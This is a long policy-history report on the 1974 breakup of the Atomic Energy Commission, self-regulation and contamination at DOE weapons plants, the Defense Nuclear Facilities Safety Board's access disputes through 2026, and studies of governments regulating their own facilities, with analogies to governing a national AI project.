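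Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, which a utility was building on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued the AEC. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the agency on every main point and wrote that its "crabbed interpretation" made a mockery of the law. The AEC had to rewrite its rules and review dozens of plants again, and it issued very few new licences for about 18 months.

The AEC had legal as well as promotional reasons for its caution. In 1969 another appeals court had agreed that the agency had no power over the heat that plants discharged into rivers and bays. But the new law had changed this, and the AEC chose the reading of it that would delay the fewest plants. James Schlesinger, who became chairman a month after the ruling, decided not to appeal. He told industry leaders that the AEC should act as a referee serving the public interest and that they would have to fight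 their own political battles.

The next dispute was about the central safety system of the new plants. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if a large cooling pipe breaks, emergency pumps must flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests at the AEC's Idaho site in late 1970 and early 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the model core. The AEC reasonably objected that the small apparatus did not represent a real plant, and it issued interim standards in June 1971.

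Hearings on those standards opened in January 1972 and continued into the summer of 1973. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based in Massachusetts, cross-examined the AEC's witnesses and revealed that several of the agency's own researchers in Idaho and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, doubted the standards. Some described pressure from headquarters to keep quiet. The division that paid for their safety research was also developing a new generation of reactors, and it gave the new reactors priority. The AEC's regulators therefore depended on its reactor developers to fund the safety research they needed on existing plants.

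In 1973 the AEC's last chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from that division. At the end of the year the commissioners tightened the standards, lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The AEC could correct itself, but in both disputes it did so after outsiders had forced it to reveal its reasoning, through a court or cross-examination.

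### What the Act divided

The U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), which President Ford signed on 11 October, gave the NRC the AEC's "licensing and related regulatory functions". The AEC's other functions went to ERDA unless the Act provided otherwise. ERDA also took over research on coal, solar power and geothermal energy from other departments.

| Activity | Who ran it from 1975 | Who regulated its safety |
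|---|---|---|
| Commercial power reactors | Utilities | NRC |
| Nuclear material in private hands | Licensed companies | NRC |
| New demonstration reactors supplying a utility's grid | ERDA, often with utilities | NRC |
| Long-term storage of ERDA's high-level waste, outside research | ERDA | NRC |
| Nuclear weapons research and production | ERDA and its contractors | ERDA |
| Most research reactors and laboratories | ERDA and its contractors | ERDA |

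The NRC could regulate only a few kinds of ERDA facilities: demonstration reactors that fed a utility's grid or tested a design for commercial use, and certain storage sites for highly radioactive waste. The Act also kept ERDA responsible for the safety of its own facilities, so the agency that ran the nuclear weapons plants also regulated them.

Five commissioners run the NRC. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", though this for-cause protection has weakened in practice since 2025. The president also chooses the chairman and can replace that person as chairman at any time. ERDA's administrator had no fixed term and no for-cause protection.

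AEC commissioners had also served five-year terms and could be removed only for the same reasons. They still withheld the Brookhaven figures, because the pressure to do so came from their duty to promote the industry rather than from fear of dismissal by the president. The larger change in 1974 was that the NRC's commissioners had no reactor program to run.

Congress also addressed the problem that the cooling hearings had exposed. The Act gave the NRC its own office of research and required ERDA to help, including by giving the NRC access to its facilities. In its report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations wrote that federal regulators would for the first time have research staff independent of the programs promoting nuclear power. Most of the experiments would still take place in laboratories ERDA owned.

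ERDA was much larger than the NRC. A budget-office memorandum in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) put ERDA's funds for the coming year at $4.19 billion and the NRC's at about $140 million, or roughly 3% as much. ERDA would have about 7,100 employees, not counting some 85,000 people who worked for its contractors, and the NRC would have 1,900. Weapons work took the largest share of the money ERDA inherited from the AEC. More recently, stockpile management, research and cleanup from weapons work have taken more than two-thirds of the Department of Energy's budget, according to an estimate by Boyle that the department quoted when announcing the new history (Department of Energy, 2025).

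### Why it happened in 1974

The NRC (2014) described the split as an American lead in "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". The conflict of interest mattered, but critics had been pointing it out since the 1950s, so it doesn't explain why Congress acted in 1974.

Energy policy explains most of the timing. In 1971 President Nixon first proposed gathering the government's energy programs into a new department. The department would have controlled the AEC's research policy and funding, but the AEC would otherwise have stayed intact and kept its regulators. In June 1973 he proposed a single research agency built from the AEC's laboratories and a separate commission for licensing. Arab oil producers began their embargo that October. In November Nixon asked Congress on television to pass this part of his program before the rest.

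The AEC was the obvious base for an energy agency because it had the laboratories and the scientists. Once those laboratories were also going to work on coal and solar energy, there was little reason to keep the licensing of nuclear plants with them. The White House therefore gave up very little by separating the two. Its memorandum to Ford listed consolidating energy research as the bill's first purpose and separating regulation as the second, describing the separation as "a reform long sought by many groups".

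Concern about regulation had much more influence on the details. The administration's bill would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, let its existing members stay without a new Senate vote and kept the regulatory division as it was. The Senate committee rejected this. It described the regulators as "weak and undernourished" and published figures showing that regulation's share of the AEC's combined spending on civilian reactor development and regulation was 3.8% in 1969 and 14% in 1974. It wanted new Senate confirmations, a limit on how many members could belong to one party, and independent research, all of which became law in some form.

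The committee also worried about security. An internal AEC study had found the protection of weapons-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate", partly because the regulators gave more attention to reactor accidents. The senators expected the country's 43 reactors to become 1,000 by the year 2000, with large amounts of plutonium moving between them, and they wanted a regulator that could grow with the industry. The country actually had about a hundred power reactors in 2000.

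An early law-review article, *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974*, attributed the AEC's abolition to criticism of the agency and questioned whether its successor would protect the public interest. The legislative record supports a more mixed explanation, in which the energy crisis gave the president a reason to break up the agency and years of criticism gave Congress a fairly clear idea of what the new regulator should look like. Without the oil embargo, the AEC might have continued reforming itself for several more years.

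Neither successor agency was secure. ERDA merged into the DOE after less than three years. Wellock and Boyle end their account in the early 1980s, when both the NRC and the DOE survived attempts to dismantle them.

### The case against a safety-only regulator

Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, thinks the split was a mistake. He argues that an agency responsible only for safety loses nothing when it refuses or delays a plant, so it has no reason to count the cheap electricity that people go without or the deaths from the coal they burn instead. He recalls an Indonesian regulator who told him that the problems of coal were not his concern, because his job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible. Devanney expects stagnation if such an agency has the final say.

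He supports this with examples from three countries. The AEC's plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated and, he writes, harmed no member of the public. France built its reactors while its safety office was part of the industry ministry and the state utility largely set its own standards. Japan built about 60 reactors while its regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for energy supply. All three countries later created separate regulators. Devanney would prefer to let the market set the balance between power and safety, through fixed compensation for harm, but if a bureaucracy must do it, he wants that bureaucracy to be responsible for both.

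The argument about incentives is sound but incomplete. A regulator takes the blame for an accident it allowed and very little blame for a plant that nobody built. But a promoter also has reason to care about safety, because a serious accident could ruin the industry. Partly for this reason, Ramey, whom one industry official called the industry's best friend at the AEC, paid more attention to regulation than any other commissioner.

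But that reason for caution is also a reason for secrecy. The AEC suppressed the Brookhaven figures because an alarming estimate of an accident would have damaged the industry, as an accident itself would have. The combined agency Devanney wants would decide how much risk the public should bear while controlling what the public knew about that risk.

Devanney's historical cases are weaker than they look. Utilities were already complaining in the mid-1960s that AEC licensing was slow and unpredictable, and the long pause after Calvert Cliffs happened under the AEC. Slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 discouraged American orders after the split. By his own account, France completed its independent regulator in 2006, after it had built nearly all the reactors it needed. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 happened under the Japanese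 arrangement he praises.

A legislature can also require a separate regulator to consider benefits without making it promote the industry. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. This addresses much of Devanney's complaint, but only works if the regulator remains free to refuse a licence.

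### How far the comparison with AI holds

American policymakers now routinely compare AI to nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that a congressional commission called in 2024 for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. She finds the analogy useful as a warning about concentrated power, because an American president alone can order a nuclear launch and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may harm millions. But she adds that a weapon does its damage directly, while much of the harm from AI would come from people who misuse a model after its release.

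Tooze (2026) makes a broader objection in *Against historic normalization*. He argues that people reach for history when they are uncertain and tend to choose stories with a reassuring end, such as a nuclear arms race that the two sides managed. The AEC's history can mislead in the same way if it is told as the story of a conflict of interest that Congress noticed and fixed.

The organisational parts of the story apply fairly well to AI. A national AI project could give its safety staff a separate building and chief, and still have one director decide whether to publish a bad test result. Its regulators could depend on the project for computing power and experiments, as the AEC's regulators depended on the reactor division. The old argument about scarce experts would also apply again, since many of the people able to judge a frontier model already work for its developers.

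The technical parts of the AEC's reactor licensing apply poorly to AI. A reactor stays where it was built, and the AEC approved each one twice, before construction and before operation, usually several years apart. A training run may last only months, and anyone who obtains the finished model can copy or modify it. An AI regulator would therefore need to act during development and keep monitoring the model after release, rather than only license the finished product.

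Ownership is a larger problem. Congress designed the NRC's powers for utilities, but a national AI project would have more in common with ERDA's laboratories and weapons plants, which the Act left to regulate themselves. ERDA's successor, the DOE, now runs the Genesis Mission. Copying the 1974 split exactly would therefore produce a strong regulator for private AI companies and leave the government's own project to regulate itself.

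*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same was true of nuclear weapons. The Act of 1974 was also domestic, written to answer environmental groups, courts, utilities and voters who lived near reactors. When the State Department commented on the bill, it discussed cooperation with other countries on energy research and military uses of the atom, and did not raise treaty compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was then two years old, but Soviet leaders cared about the factories that made American warheads, which stayed with ERDA, and had no reason to care who licensed American power plants.

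## Nuclear weapons plants after 1974: the part that kept regulating itself

The nuclear weapons plants were the part of the AEC most like a national AI project, and the Act of 1974 left their regulation to the agency that ran them. That agency, first ERDA and then the DOE, wrote the plants' safety rules and decided whether anyone had broken them.

### Why the plants stayed outside the NRC's authority

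The licensing requirement in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 did not apply to facilities that contractors built or ran for the AEC, so the AEC had never licensed its own weapons plants. In 1974 Congress could move existing licensing work to the NRC fairly easily, but to put the weapons plants under the NRC, it would have had to create a power that no agency had held. Most of the AEC's critics were also worried about commercial reactors, not weapons plants.

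Defence officials also had reasons to oppose outside regulation. A regulator that could refuse a licence could stop the production of warheads. The NRC decided contested licences in public hearings, while the designs and output of the plants were secret.

Private companies did the work under contract, among them DuPont at Savannah River in South Carolina, Rockwell International at Rocky Flats in Colorado and National Lead at Fernald in Ohio. The department's headquarters issued safety instructions, called orders, which bound a company only through its contract. A field office supervised both production and safety, and could cut the company's bonus if dissatisfied. The government promised to cover damages from a nuclear accident and usually paid the contractor's legal costs. As a result, neither the department nor the company had much money at risk if the plant was unsafe.

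The DOE and its predecessors had operated with very little independent inspection or licensing since 1946, according to *Department of Energy* (1998), a review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office).

### Contamination at Hanford, Fernald and Rocky Flats

Hanford, in Washington State, made about two-thirds of the country's weapons plutonium between 1944 and 1987. Its operators stored the most radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, which hold roughly 56 million gallons. The DOE knows or suspects that 67 of the tanks have leaked, releasing about a million gallons into the soil. The operators also poured more than 400 billion gallons of less radioactive liquid straight into the ground.

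Hanford's chimneys released about 740,000 curies of radioactive iodine, most of it before 1948. The Three Mile Island accident released roughly 20 curies of the same iodine. Families downwind of Hanford drank milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. They learned of the releases only in 1986, when the DOE published 19,000 pages of old documents under pressure from residents and journalists.

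Fernald, near Cincinnati, processed uranium from 1952 to 1989. Scientists later estimated that the plant had released about 310 tonnes of uranium into the air. In late 1984 its neighbours learned that a faulty dust collector had released nearly 300 pounds of uranium oxide, and that three wells outside the fence were contaminated. The DOE had known about the wells since 1981. The neighbours sued National Lead, and in 1989 the government settled the case for $78 million, which it paid because it had promised to cover the company against such claims.

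Rocky Flats, near Denver, shaped plutonium into pits, the cores of warheads. The plant had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. Drums left outdoors also leaked plutonium into the soil, and wind carried the contaminated soil off the site. Inspectors later found about 28 kilograms of plutonium in the ventilation ducts, enough for several bombs.

The DOE finished cleaning up Rocky Flats in 2005, for about $7 billion, and Fernald in 2006, for $4.4 billion. Since 2019 its accounts have listed more than $500 billion in remaining environmental costs across all its sites. A July 2026 House defence bill would authorise nearly $7.2 billion for a year of defence cleanup, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*. At that rate, ignoring inflation, the work would take about 70 years.

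Much of this damage happened during the Second World War and the early Cold War, when any regulator would have known little about radioactive waste and faced great pressure to allow production, so self-regulation after 1974 doesn't account for all of it. The case against self-regulation is stronger for the 1980s. By then the NRC was licensing private plants that handled uranium, while the DOE let Fernald's neighbours drink from wells it knew were contaminated. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) blames the harm on the government shielding the plants from outside oversight to maximise production.

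### Outside checks from 1984 to 1992

In 1983 the DOE disclosed that its Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, could not account for about 2.4 million pounds of mercury. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued. A 1976 law on hazardous waste applied to federal facilities, but the DOE argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants. In April 1984, in *LEAF v. Hodel*, a federal judge ruled that Y-12 had to obey the hazardous-waste law and had broken the Clean Water Act by discharging pollutants without a permit. State and federal environmental officials could now enforce that law on chemical waste at weapons plants. In 1987 the DOE accepted that they could also regulate the chemical part of waste that was both toxic and radioactive.

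The 1986 Chernobyl disaster drew attention to the reactors that made plutonium for weapons. One of them, at Hanford, used graphite, as Chernobyl's did, and lacked the kind of containment building used at commercial reactors. In 1987, a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the DOE relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, and recommended outside oversight. The panel also praised the contractors' record of avoiding accidents, and supporters of self-regulation quoted that praise in Congress.

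Congress responded with two laws in 1988. The Price-Anderson Amendments Act let the DOE fine its contractors up to $100,000 a day for breaking nuclear safety rules. The DOE first had to turn its orders into formal regulations, which took years. Congress also exempted several non-profit operators, including the University of California at Los Alamos, until 2005. The fines made contractors more answerable to the DOE without subjecting the DOE to outside oversight. The second law, a defence bill that President Reagan signed in September, created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent agency that advises the energy secretary.

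The most dramatic check came on 6 June 1989, when more than 70 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) searched Rocky Flats for evidence of environmental crimes. They got through the gates by arranging a meeting about a supposed terrorist threat, so one part of the government had to deceive another to inspect its plant. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten crimes and paid $18.5 million, less than the DOE had paid it in bonuses over three of the years in question. No DOE official faced charges. The plant stopped making pits in 1989 and never resumed, and the country made none for its stockpile until 2007.

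Ohio had meanwhile tried to fine the DOE over Fernald. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the department for past violations, because sovereign immunity protects a government from claims it has not agreed to face. Congress reversed much of this ruling in October with the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which lets states fine federal agencies under the hazardous-waste law.

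These checks left a gap. By the end of 1992, a state could fine the DOE over a leaking drum of solvent. But the most serious danger at the plants was the handling of plutonium inside weapons buildings, and the only outside body overseeing it, the DNFSB, could not order the DOE to make it safer.

### How the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board works

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has five seats. The president nominates experts in nuclear safety, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board normally needs a quorum of three to vote. The party limit protects it from domination by one party, but the appointment rules let a president weaken it by nominating nobody.

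The law explicitly gives the DNFSB a limited role. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a DOE official's briefing (Sosson, 2026), quotes the legal text, which describes the board as informing the energy secretary "in the role of the Secretary as operator and regulator". Congress therefore wrote the conflict of interest into the statute and gave the secretary an independent adviser to manage it.

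The board has much more power to investigate than to make changes. It can hold hearings, issue subpoenas, investigate accidents, review the design of new plants and demand reports from the DOE. Its staff work permanently at several sites. The law requires the secretary to cooperate fully and to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. Its authority does not cover the navy's reactors, the transport of nuclear weapons or the safety of weapon designs.

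When the board finds a serious problem, it can send the secretary a formal recommendation and publish it. The board must consider cost and technical feasibility when it does so. The secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part. If the secretary rejects it, the board can repeat it, and the secretary must then make a final decision and explain that decision to Congress. If the secretary accepts it, the DOE has to write an implementation plan and carry it out within a year, or tell Congress why it is late. In an emergency, the board also sends its recommendation to the president.

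The board cannot compel the DOE to act at any stage. It relies on the secretary's reluctance to reject expert advice in public and on the congressional committees that control the budget. This worked well for a decade. In its report on external regulation, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998) counted 174 specific recommendations in 38 sets, none of which a secretary had rejected. These recommendations led the DOE to bring its safety standards closer to the NRC's, create its first department-wide training qualifications for technical staff, and plan safety together with the work.

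A perfect acceptance rate could also mean that the board avoided asking for anything a secretary would refuse. Secretaries later began to refuse some recommendations. The DOE rejected one from 2019 on the tritium plants at Savannah River. ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg* (2020) reports that in June 2020 the department rejected eight of the 11 parts of another recommendation, on changes to its main nuclear safety regulation.

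Accepting a recommendation did not guarantee that the DOE would act on it, either. The DOE accepted a recommendation to strengthen its safety requirements and promised a new nuclear safety order by December 2024, but in May 2025 it told the board that it could not say when the order would be ready.

### The debate over external regulation in the 1990s

Hazel O'Leary, who became energy secretary in 1993, wanted to replace self-regulation. In early 1994 four members of the House proposed a bill to have the NRC license all new DOE weapons and research facilities. John Ahearne, a former NRC chairman, testified for the bill, and John Conway, the DNFSB's chairman, testified against it. The bill died in committee.

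O'Leary then appointed a 25-member advisory committee, with Ahearne as one of its chairmen. In December 1995 the committee recommended that either the NRC or a rebuilt DNFSB regulate nuclear safety at every DOE nuclear facility. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) would handle most worker protection, and the EPA and states would handle environmental protection. Joseph DiNunno, a DNFSB member on the committee, recorded his reservations in a letter to the chairmen, published by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1995). He said that Congress should either confirm that the existing system was good enough or change it.

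A second group, made up mostly of DOE officials, examined the details. In December 1996, O'Leary chose its more expensive option, which would have put all DOE nuclear facilities under NRC regulation over about ten years and then abolished the DNFSB. The NRC voted to support external regulation in March 1997.

After O'Leary left, the DOE became more cautious. In November 1997 it agreed with the NRC on a two-year trial of "simulated regulation", in which NRC staff reviewed facilities as if they were licensing them. The first three, none of which built weapons, were a research laboratory at Berkeley in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge, and a pool at Savannah River that stored used reactor fuel from other sites. GAO warned that a trial of six to ten sites could not reflect the size and complexity of the DOE's operations and would leave many critical questions open. OSHA and the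 NRC both doubted the department's commitment.

Congress asked the DNFSB what its role should be if external regulation went ahead. The board answered in November 1998 that external regulation would be a mistake. Its main concern was delay, because licensing would bring hearings and appeals that opponents of nuclear weapons could use to stop new facilities, including ones the DOE needed for safety. The NRC has no stake in the success of what it regulates, so in the board's view it could overrule the president and Congress on a matter of national defence.

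The board also thought the usual penalties would fail, because refusing a licence would halt vital work and a fine would take money from the safety improvements the public wanted. It thought another layer of government would add nothing, and that the DOE could earn trust by working safely and listening to the citizen advisory boards near its sites.

External regulation would also have been expensive. The NRC expected to need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and $150 million to $200 million a year, while the DNFSB had cost less than $15 million a year on average. DOE staff estimated that the change would cost the department $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion. The lower figure assumed that one licence could cover many buildings and that contractors would become 40% more productive over ten years.

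Supporters of external regulation could answer several of these points. GAO had criticised the DOE's self-regulation for years, and the contamination showed what self-regulation could lead to. The cost estimates covered only regulation, but cleaning up Rocky Flats cost about as much as the DOE's higher estimate for the whole reform. An external regulator could also fine the contractor instead of the department, a power the DOE already had.

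The hazardous-waste law also showed how to protect national security while keeping outside regulation. It applies to federal sites but lets the president exempt one when the country's paramount interest requires it. President Clinton exempted a secret air force base in Nevada in 1995. With a similar clause, a regulator could have issued binding orders to weapons plants, and a president who wanted to override an order would have had to take responsibility for doing so.

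The argument about delay was harder to answer. Enforcement at Rocky Flats had contributed to a long gap in pit production, though a plant that had followed the law might have avoided the raid. The DNFSB also had a stake in the outcome, since the reform it was advising Congress on might abolish it. This doesn't make its arguments wrong, and it knew the weapons plants better than any other outside agency.

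In November 1998, Bill Richardson, the new energy secretary, wrote to the board that he understood its concerns (Department of Energy, 1998). The NRC's staff concluded from the trial that, with few changes, they could regulate most facilities of the kind they had visited. But in 1999 Richardson decided not to seek external regulation.

In the same year, the DOE removed its independent safety overseers from its sites, saying they duplicated the work of the offices running the programs. In 2008, GAO's *Nuclear Safety* found that the department still preferred oversight by those program offices. The department's central safety office did not review the documents that set out each facility's hazards and controls. GAO urged Congress to consider giving the oversight job to the NRC or the DNFSB if the DOE did not improve, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but Congress left the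 system as it was.

### The 2018 order on access

The DNFSB cannot give the DOE orders, so it depends heavily on information. In 1996 the department worked with the board to write the first version of its manual for staff on working with the board. In May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it wrote without the board's collaboration. Dan Brouillette, the deputy energy secretary, argued that the old manual had blurred responsibilities. He saw the DOE as the "owner and regulator" of the plants and the board as an outside adviser.

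The board's chairman protested that the order put workers and other people on the sites outside the board's oversight and improperly limited its access to information. The energy secretary replied that the order would not hinder the board's work. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) compared the order with the law and mostly supported the board's objections. GAO found that the order restricted access in ways the law did not. It also found that other provisions departed from long-standing practices, which had included letting the board's staff attend certain safety meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

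The board itself was in poor condition. In 2017 its then-chairman privately proposed that the White House abolish it. In November 2018 a study found that the board had "underperformed" and that its relationship with the DOE was at an all-time low (Leone, 2018, *DNFSB Has ‘Underperformed’; Relationship With DOE at ‘All-Time Low,’ New Report Says*).

Congress settled the immediate dispute in December 2019 by amending the law to confirm the board's authority and its responsibility for workers' safety, and to limit the secretary's grounds for refusing access. DOE issued a revised order in June 2020. GAO still worried that the department could read the remaining grounds for refusal broadly, and recommended that the department and the board sign a written agreement, which they did in February 2022.

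### A board with one member

Joyce Connery, who had chaired the DNFSB since 2021, retired in early 2025, leaving two members, Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee. Most accounts, including *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025), date the loss of the quorum to January 2025. But the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability (2025), a network of groups near nuclear sites, wrote in September that the law still gave the two members a temporary one-year quorum.

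The question stopped mattering when Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025. That left Lee as the only member, with a term that runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Without a quorum, the board cannot vote on a new formal recommendation. Its staff can still inspect plants and ask for documents because the board delegated some of its functions before Summers left.

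The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported no refusals of information in the first half of 2025. In January 2026 it told Congress that the Department of Energy (DOE) had still not formally refused anything, but that slow answers were already affecting the board's work (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). The board's staff had tried for five months to discuss fire safety at PULSE, an underground laboratory in Nevada where scientists test how plutonium behaves without setting off a nuclear explosion. While they waited, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the DOE's weapons program, conditionally exempted PULSE from requirements that included automatic fire suppression. The NNSA's own experts had found no technical justification for an exemption.

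On 10 March two senior officials, James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson of the DOE's cleanup office, sent new instructions to the managers of the field offices. Lee objected in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 29 April, with the memo attached. In it the DNFSB disputed four of the memo's main points:

| Subject | DOE memo | DNFSB's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the board may see | DOE headquarters and lawyers decide doubtful cases | The law leaves this to the board, and the secretary may refuse only people who lack a clearance or have no need for the access |
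| Draft safety rules | Staff must not share drafts or internal deliberations | Congress confirmed the board's access in 2019 and only forbade it to publish such papers |
| Information about weapons | The safety of weapons is generally outside the board's functions | The same clause gives the board any weapons information it needs for its own work |
| Requests that staff doubt | Staff should hold back and refer the request upward | The law requires prompt access and full cooperation |

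The memo is right that the DNFSB cannot direct operations and that some buildings at weapons sites have nothing to do with nuclear defence. The board has the better argument on drafts and weapons information, because the memo leaves out or contradicts words in the statute. The dispute over who decides is closer, because the law lets the board judge what it needs to carry out its responsibilities, but the DOE can argue that someone else must decide where those responsibilities end. The board's lawyer had asked for a meeting on 18 March, but the DOE's lawyers had not answered by late April.

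Access to drafts matters more than usual in 2026 because the DOE is rewriting many of its safety rules, some of which it also applies to new civilian reactors. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Chronicles Concerns Regarding Lack of Access* (2026) says that a program called Project Velocity is reviewing up to 80 orders. The group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, also says that Wright has approved dropping the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, and that Los Alamos has raised its own yearly dose limit for workers from 1 rem to the legal maximum of 5. The board asked for Wright's memo on the subject by 6 January and had not received it by late April. The board can still advise on a rule after the DOE adopts it, but the department then has much less reason to listen.

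In July the DNFSB told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". The DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. The board had also been unable to finish reviewing the electrical testers at Pantex, which could create a serious hazard if they sent stray current into a nuclear explosive. The NNSA had paused its help with that review the day after the March memo, saying it needed to check whether the board had authority over the subject.

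Two of the refusals concerned meetings and schedules for the plutonium experiments in Nevada. The DNFSB wanted access for safety reasons and has no role in checking treaty compliance. But foreign governments have to rely on American assurances that these experiments stay below the threshold of a nuclear explosion, and the department withheld the schedules even from an American agency with security-cleared staff.

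The Department of Energy (2026) gave a much more favourable public account in May, when it told Congress that it had given the board more than 3,000 documents in answer to 181 requests and had taken part in 12 meetings or briefings. Those figures cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, before most of the refusals. They show that the department had been able to cooperate on a large scale, but not whether the board's complaints about 2026 are justified.

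The disputes have also reduced what the public can see. In July the DNFSB stopped posting its weekly and monthly site reports while it worked with the DOE on a review of sensitive information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. In August the DOE remade the Hanford citizen advisory board, one of those the DNFSB praised in 1998, without the agreement of others involved in the cleanup, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026).

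The board's staff continue to find problems. After a June fire in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling plutonium, the DNFSB warned Congress that it was the fourth preventable fire of this kind at Los Alamos since 2023. Most of the building's glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression they are supposed to have, according to *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026). A September staff report found that the DOE's underground waste site in New Mexico had narrowly avoided two accidents in August, according to *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026).

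By mid-November the White House had still not nominated enough people to fill the board, according to the Arms Control Association. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on 23 November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site. The board had complained that it could not see records including unredacted reports by senior officials and schedules of highly hazardous work.

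## Evidence on whether self-checking fails

The DOE's weapons plants regulated themselves and did badly, but one case can't establish that self-checking usually fails. Broader evidence comes from thousands of American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and from several hundred Indian factories. Two other nuclear programs also contrast sharply with the DOE's plants. An American program largely oversees itself and has an excellent record, while a British weapons program accepted an outside regulator.

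### Why agencies struggle to regulate each other

In *Can the government regulate itself?* (National Affairs, 1977), the political scientist James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal asked what happens when one public agency has to change the behaviour of another. They suggested that this problem got less attention than red tape but might matter more, and they doubted that governments could solve it. Koppell's *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (1998) sorts their reasons into four obstacles.

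First, a regulator may have less financial leverage over a public agency. The federal government could threaten a private hospital with the loss of its Medicare payments, but it could not do this to veterans' hospitals, which Congress funded directly. Second, agencies have competing goals. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, partly because its mission was to supply cheap electricity. Third, a regulator has no control over another agency's budget, staff or structure. Finally, an agency that dislikes an order can look for allies elsewhere in government, and most constitutional scholars thought that courts could not settle a dispute between two agencies.

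Such allies later proved useful to the TVA. It lost in court because its Tellico Dam in Tennessee violated the Endangered Species Act, but Congress then exempted the dam.

Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They thought that people who wanted more regulation might have to leave daily management in private hands. If they were right, anyone who wants AI to be strictly regulated has a reason to oppose a national AI project.

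Koppell pointed out that all of Wilson and Rachal's examples were public bodies, so they had no evidence that private ones were easier to regulate. He also thought they exaggerated regulators' power over companies. For example, withholding money from a hospital hurts its patients, and officials rarely do it. His small review of published case studies found no dramatic difference between regulating public and private bodies, though the courts played a different role when the regulated body was public.

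### Public and private facilities under the same laws

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) made the comparison that Wilson and Rachal lacked, using EPA records on publicly and privately owned facilities that did the same work under the same law. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities.

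Ownership of these facilities was not random, so the researchers used regression to separate its effect from other influences. They controlled for each facility's characteristics and earlier violations; the surrounding county's income, unemployment and racial makeup; and differences between states and years.

The air law has two grades of violation. A facility can be out of compliance in general or, for serious and often persistent failures, a "high-priority violator". Under the water law, a utility commits a health violation if its water contains too much of a contaminant or it skips a required treatment, and a monitoring violation if it fails to test its water properly or report the results on time.

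| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the air law | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violator under the air law | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations under the water law | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations under the water law | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
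| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The absolute differences are small. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance in a given year, so a 9% increase means roughly one more violator for every hundred facilities. When Konisky and Teodoro added all other large air polluters to the comparison, the difference was no longer statistically significant, probably because the facilities were too varied.

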